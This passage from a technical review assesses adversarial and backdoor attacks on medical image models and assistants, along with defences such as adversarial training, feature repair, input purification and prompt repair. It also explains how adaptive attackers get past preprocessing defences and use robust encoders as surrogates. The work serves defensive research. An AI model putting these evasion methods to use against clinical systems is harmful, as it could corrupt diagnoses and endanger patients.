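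These figures don't apply directly to medical scans. An attack on a photograph counts as successful if the assistant describes a market instead of a dog, but a radiologist would dismiss a report that described the wrong organ, so a dangerous medical attack has to change the clinically important part of the answer and leave most of the rest intact. Repeating MedFocusLeak on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, with unaltered scans as a control, would give a more useful estimate.

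In all the medical experiments in this section, researchers altered the images themselves, and none of the studies describes tampering with a scan in actual patient care. Zhang and colleagues present a hypothetical scenario in which an attacker compromises a scanner, a hospital's image archive or cloud storage. An intruder with that access could also swap two patients' files, which would not require a surrogate model.

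## Experiments with defences

If one attack on a shared encoder can harm every task built on it, one repair to the encoder might protect them all. The argument is simple for a linear head. Suppose no perturbation within the budget moves an image's embedding by more than r. A head with weights w then changes its score by at most

|w · (f(x + δ) − f(x))| ≤ ‖w‖ · r

whatever the task. A steadier encoder therefore helps every head, though some tasks gain less because more of their images lie close to the decision threshold. All the tasks also share any loss of accuracy on clean images, and fine-tuning the encoder can undo the protection.

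### Adversarial training on tissue images

In adversarial training, developers attack a model while training it so that it learns to resist those attacks. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) applies this to tissue images without using diagnostic labels. Its method, HSAT, uses the fact that each tile belongs to a slide and each slide to a patient.

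Each training batch holds 512 images from 64 patients, with two slides per patient, two tiles per slide and two randomly edited copies of each tile. An image has partners at three levels: the other copy of its tile, the images from its slide and the images from its patient. If z is an image's embedding, the loss for image i at one level is

loss(i) = − average over partners h of log [ exp(cos(zᵢ, z_h)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) ]

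where j runs over the other 511 images. This resembles BiomedCLIP's loss, with related images in place of captions.

Training then alternates between attacking the encoder and updating it. PGD changes the images by up to 8/255 in five steps to raise the sum of the three losses, which pushes each image away from its own tile, slide and patient. The update then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the same sum on the altered images.

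With the tile level alone, as in earlier methods for photographs, accuracy on single tiles under a white-box attack at 8/255 was 50.3%. Adding the slide level raised it to 55.1%, and also adding the patient level raised it to 57.0%.

Malik and colleagues used OpenSRH, a set of microscope images of brain tumours from 303 patients, with seven classes. They froze each encoder and classified a test tile by finding the training tiles with the nearest embeddings. In the transfer test, each of five encoders served as the surrogate for the other four at 8/255. Two of the encoders were trained with HSAT and three with an earlier method that uses the same hierarchy but no attacks. The table gives results for single tiles.

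| Encoder and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under white-box attack | Average drop under transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, earlier method | 80.1% | 13.1% | 31.7 points |
| ResNet-50, HSAT | 66.5% | 57.0% | 2.3 points |
| WideResNet-50, earlier method | 79.2% | 20.9% | 32.2 points |
| WideResNet-50, HSAT | 68.4% | 53.1% | 3.3 points |

Malik and colleagues summarise the transfer results for tiles, slides and patients as drops of 3–4% for HSAT and 25–30% for the earlier method.

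This protection lowers clean accuracy by 11 to 14 points on tiles and 5 to 8 on whole slides. The HSAT version of ResNet-50 therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attackers alter more than about 46% of tiles, or about 38% for WideResNet-50. Attackers would presumably alter a much smaller share of a hospital's tiles. A hospital might still prefer the robust encoder because an attacker can choose which patients to harm, but that encoder would make more mistakes on unaltered images.

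A small drop in accuracy can also be misleading. The version trained only at the tile level lost just half a point under the white-box attack, but its clean accuracy was only 50.8%. HSAT is more useful despite its larger drop. The transfer test doesn't include the tile-only version, so we can't tell how much the hierarchy helps against transfer attacks.

Malik and colleagues report no noise control. Perturbations computed on the two HSAT encoders lowered the three ordinary encoders' accuracy by 20 to 24 points, and for each target, the choice of HSAT surrogate changed the result by less than half a point. This could mean that the ordinary encoders are fragile to any disturbance of this strength, which a noise control would have tested. If so, part of HSAT's advantage is a useful resistance to disturbed images in general, not specific to transfer attacks.

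None of these encoders is of foundation-model scale. ResNet-50 has about 26 million weights, compared with 681 million for UNI2-h, and Malik and colleagues trained on 229,000 tiles, compared with more than 200 million for UNI2-h. Each training step also needs five extra gradient computations for the attack, which would take a lot of compute at UNI2-h's size. UNI2-h was trained with self-distillation and masked-image modelling, so developers would have to adapt HSAT's loss or replace the training recipe.

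The study also tests only one task, classifying the seven tumour classes, and draws its training and test images from the same collection. It therefore can't show that one robust encoder protects many tasks. To test that, researchers would have to train several heads on a frozen HSAT encoder, for example for tumour grade and gene mutations, and give them all the same perturbed tiles.

Developers could reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by computing one universal perturbation, such as Wang and colleagues' UTAP, and reusing it throughout the training of a pathology encoder. This appears to be untested. The closest experiment, HSAT, computes new perturbations for every batch. An encoder trained on one fixed pattern might learn to ignore only that pattern, so a fair test would use new patterns computed after training, some using the trained encoder and some using other encoders.

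### A cheaper method for a different threat

In *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2024) leave the encoder unchanged and train a small network on its output. Their method, RAN, needs much less compute than adversarial training, but it assumes the adversarial noise is in the pretraining data, not in the scan a user submits.

To simulate this, they altered 5% to 30% of the image-caption pairs in a radiology collection and trained a CLIP model on the result. In some experiments, they perturbed images so that their embeddings resembled those of unrelated images. In others, they used a language model to change up to five words of a caption, for instance to reverse a finding.

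RAN's two-layer network turns the encoder's features into new ones. It is trained with the loss

classification loss + 0.01 · (consistency + covariance) + 0.015 · margin

The consistency term keeps the new features close to the old ones. The covariance term penalises features that rise and fall together, and the margin term is meant to push the classes apart. (As printed, the margin formula would push each image away from the centre of its own class, which is presumably a misprint.)

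The table compares RAN with the same small network trained on the classification loss alone. ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert are chest X-ray classification tasks, while SLAKE and VQA-RAD contain questions about scans.

| Task | Clean pretraining, plain → RAN | 20% of images altered, plain → RAN |
|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 81.1 → 81.9 | 80.2 → 81.8 |
| CheXpert | 83.0 → 83.6 | 79.0 → 80.5 |
| SLAKE | 83.1 → 84.2 | 81.8 → 83.0 |
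| VQA-RAD | 71.7 → 72.7 | 69.9 → 71.1 |

RAN raised scores on all four tasks, by 1.2 to 1.6 points when the pretraining data included altered images and by 0.6 to 1.1 points when it did not. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the head better rather than from repairing the damage. Han and colleagues also tried RAN on four existing medical models, where it raised seven of eight scores. BiomedCLIP's score on SLAKE, for example, rose from 88.9 to 90.2.

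None of these tests involved perturbing the images that a user submits, though Han and colleagues had suitable ones. Images perturbed on CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder misled LLaVA-Med, whose descriptions became more similar to an unrelated target caption (similarity of 0.48, up from 0.25 for clean images). LLaVA-Med uses that encoder by default, so this may have been close to a white-box attack. Han and colleagues didn't test RAN against such images. There is little reason to expect RAN to stop them, since it leaves the encoder unchanged and the embeddings would move as far as before. A hospital would also have to train RAN separately for each task, so developers can't apply it just once.

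### Cleaning the image first

Preprocessing defences try to remove the perturbation from the image without changing any model, so a hospital could install one in front of all its systems.

Shang and colleagues tested four defences against Medusa, their attack on retrieval systems. Random resizing and padding shifts the perturbation out of alignment, and bit-depth reduction rounds pixel values to fewer levels. ComDefend compresses and reconstructs the image with a trained network. Diffusion purification adds noise and then uses an image generator to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. Ghosh and colleagues tested Gaussian noise and ComDefend against MedFocusLeak, their attack on medical assistants. In BAPLe++, a study of backdoored prompts, Khan and colleagues tested blur, JPEG compression, feature squeezing (which makes pixel values coarser) and pixel deflection (which replaces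 some pixels with neighbouring ones).

| Defence | Attack and target | Before | After | Cost on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Medusa, LLaVA-Med / LLaVA | 66% / 57% | 52% / 51% | Not given |
| Bit-depth reduction | Medusa, LLaVA-Med / LLaVA | 66% / 57% | 55% / 51% | Not given |
| ComDefend | Medusa, LLaVA-Med / LLaVA | 66% / 57% | 57% / 44% | Not given |
| Diffusion purification | Medusa, LLaVA-Med / LLaVA | 66% / 57% | 43% / 39% | Not given |
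| Gaussian noise or ComDefend | MedFocusLeak, Qwen2.5-VL | 0.75 | About 0.51 | Not given |
| Gaussian noise or ComDefend | MedFocusLeak, BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.68 | About 0.32 | Not given |
| Blur, JPEG, feature squeezing, pixel deflection | Backdoored prompts, several medical models | Over 90% | Reduced less consistently than by repairing the prompt | Varies strongly by model and dataset |

The "before" figures for Medusa are a best guess, because Shang and colleagues don't say which retriever or perturbation budget they used for this test. The table uses their results for BiomedCLIP at 8/255. They probably didn't use MONET, because the older attack ENS almost never worked on it without a defence but succeeded 17% to 31% of the time in this test. If the results are averages over all three retrievers, the "before" figures would be 76% and 70%, and the defences would look more effective. Either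 way, Medusa still succeeded on at least 39% of the X-rays.

Rounding does so little partly because it makes the perturbation rougher but, on average, no smaller. With four bits, a pixel value can take only 16 levels, which are 17 apart. A pixel at 120 rounds to 119, and still does if the attacker raises it by 7. Raising it by 8 gives 128, which rounds to 136, so a change of 8 becomes one of 17. Of 17 consecutive starting values, 8 move to the next level when the attacker adds 8, so the average change is still 8.

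Under defence, MedFocusLeak lost about a third of its score on Qwen2.5-VL and more than half on BioMedLlama-Vision, although Ghosh and colleagues describe it as strongly robust to defences. It stayed ahead of M-Attack only because the two attacks lost almost the same amount. Both fell by about 0.24 on Qwen2.5-VL, while on BioMedLlama-Vision MedFocusLeak fell by about 0.36 and M-Attack by about 0.35. It is unclear whether these figures are for Gaussian noise or ComDefend. For GPT-5 and Gemini, Ghosh and colleagues emphasise how similar the altered images remain to the originals, which is little evidence of whether the defence worked.

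The missing results on unaltered images matter more in medicine than for photographs, because a filter that removes faint patterns may also remove a faint nodule, and an image generator could replace a lesion with normal-looking tissue. Before installing any of these defences, a hospital would need to know how many findings its systems miss on unaltered scans when the defence is running.

For backdoored prompts, Khan and colleagues propose repairing the prompt instead. Their method, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small set of clean labelled images and pushes it away from the infected one:

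minimise classification loss − distance from the infected prompt

This reduced the backdoor's success more consistently than the image filters did, and sometimes improved clean accuracy. However, it only removes a weakness that an attacker planted in the prompt, and leaves the encoder as vulnerable to ordinary transfer attacks as it was before.

### Attackers who expect the defence

The tests of Medusa and MedFocusLeak measure how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it. An attacker who expects preprocessing can build it into the surrogate. If T is a random transformation, such as resizing, the attack becomes

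maximise the average of L(s(T(x + δ)), y) over T, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

and the resulting perturbation is one that tends to survive resizing. This needs no access to the target, only a guess about the kind of defence. Hu and colleagues already resized images at random in their attack on CLIP-based systems, and it made the attack stronger even without a defence to overcome.

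Rounding can make a model look secure even against an attacker who has its weights. In the example above, raising the pixel from 120 to 121 leaves the rounded value at 119, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The attack fails, even though a change of 8 would have altered the rounded value. An informed attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient, then restore it to check the result. Awad and colleagues note that many early defences hid gradients in this way and were later broken by adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind.

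The same caution applies to the single-tile attack on whole slides. Faint random noise restored nearly all of TITAN's accuracy on lymph nodes, but the attacker had not prepared for noise. A perturbation optimised over many random noise samples might still work against this defence, though it would probably be weaker even without the defence.

The test of HSAT was fairer because the white-box attack used the defended encoder's own gradients. But the attack ran for only ten steps and was designed to change the embedding's direction rather than the predicted class. At 4/255, one HSAT encoder's accuracy on whole slides even rose, from 76.3% to 77.0%. A longer attack aimed at the nearest wrong class would probably cause more errors.

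### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training may protect one model while giving attackers a better surrogate for attacking others. Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 network architectures on ImageNet photographs and compared them with ordinary versions. They computed attacks on eight small models, four adversarially trained and four ordinary, and applied them to sixteen larger ones at a perturbation size of 16/255. The attack, MIG, averages gradients over copies of the image ranging from nearly black to full brightness, which helps it transfer between architectures.

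The transfer results for HSAT allow a similar comparison on tissue. The table's first results column gives accuracy after the attack, and the second gives the average drop on single tiles, calculated from the published pairs. A stronger attack leaves lower accuracy and causes a larger drop.

| Surrogate → target | Photographs, accuracy left (Awad and colleagues) | Tissue, drop in points (Malik and colleagues) |
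|---|---|---|
| Ordinary → ordinary | 32.9% | 41.6 |
| Robust → ordinary | 26.6% | 21.5 |
| Ordinary → robust | 48.1% | 2.3 |
| Robust → robust | 13.2% | 4.2 |

In both studies, robust surrogates did more damage to robust targets than ordinary surrogates did, although the damage was small in the tissue study. Against ordinary targets, robust surrogates did slightly more damage than ordinary ones in the photograph study, but only about half as much in the tissue study.

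Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes models rely on meaningful parts of an object, such as an animal's head and legs, instead of fine texture. Different robust models would then depend on the same features and fail on the same attacks. They support this with maps of which pixels mattered in example images. The explanation is plausible but may not apply to tissue images, because texture often distinguishes one tumour from another.

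The studies may also disagree because their perturbation budgets differed. Awad and colleagues trained their models to resist changes of 2/255 and then attacked at 16/255, eight times as much. HSAT used 8/255 for both training and testing, and even a white-box attack at that budget lowered its encoders' scores by only 10 to 15 points. An attack that barely affects its own surrogate is unlikely to affect another model much. Protection can also fade quickly beyond the training budget. Awad and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 scored 31.5% under a white-box attack at 2/255 and 8.2% at 5/255. UTAP's budget of 20/255 is two and a half times HSAT's training budget, so HSAT's transfer losses, which were small at 8/255, may be larger against UTAP.

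A laboratory that publishes a robust medical encoder also gives anyone who downloads it a surrogate for attacks. If the results for photographs carry over to medical images, publication would add little danger for hospitals with ordinary encoders, because attackers already have ordinary surrogates that work nearly as well. It would add much more danger for hospitals with other robust encoders. The results on tissue images are more reassuring, but they come from only two small robust encoders tested at one budget.

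Awad and colleagues recommend testing both how well a robust model resists attacks and how well attacks computed on it transfer to other models. A pathology laboratory could compute one UTAP pattern on its robust encoder and another on an ordinary version of the same encoder, then apply both to UNI2-h, Virchow2 and other robust encoders at 8/255 and 20/255. If the robust encoder's pattern did no more damage than the ordinary encoder's, there would be little security reason to withhold the robust encoder's weights. Even if it did more, attackers could still use the general CLIP models that have already worked as surrogates against medical assistants.
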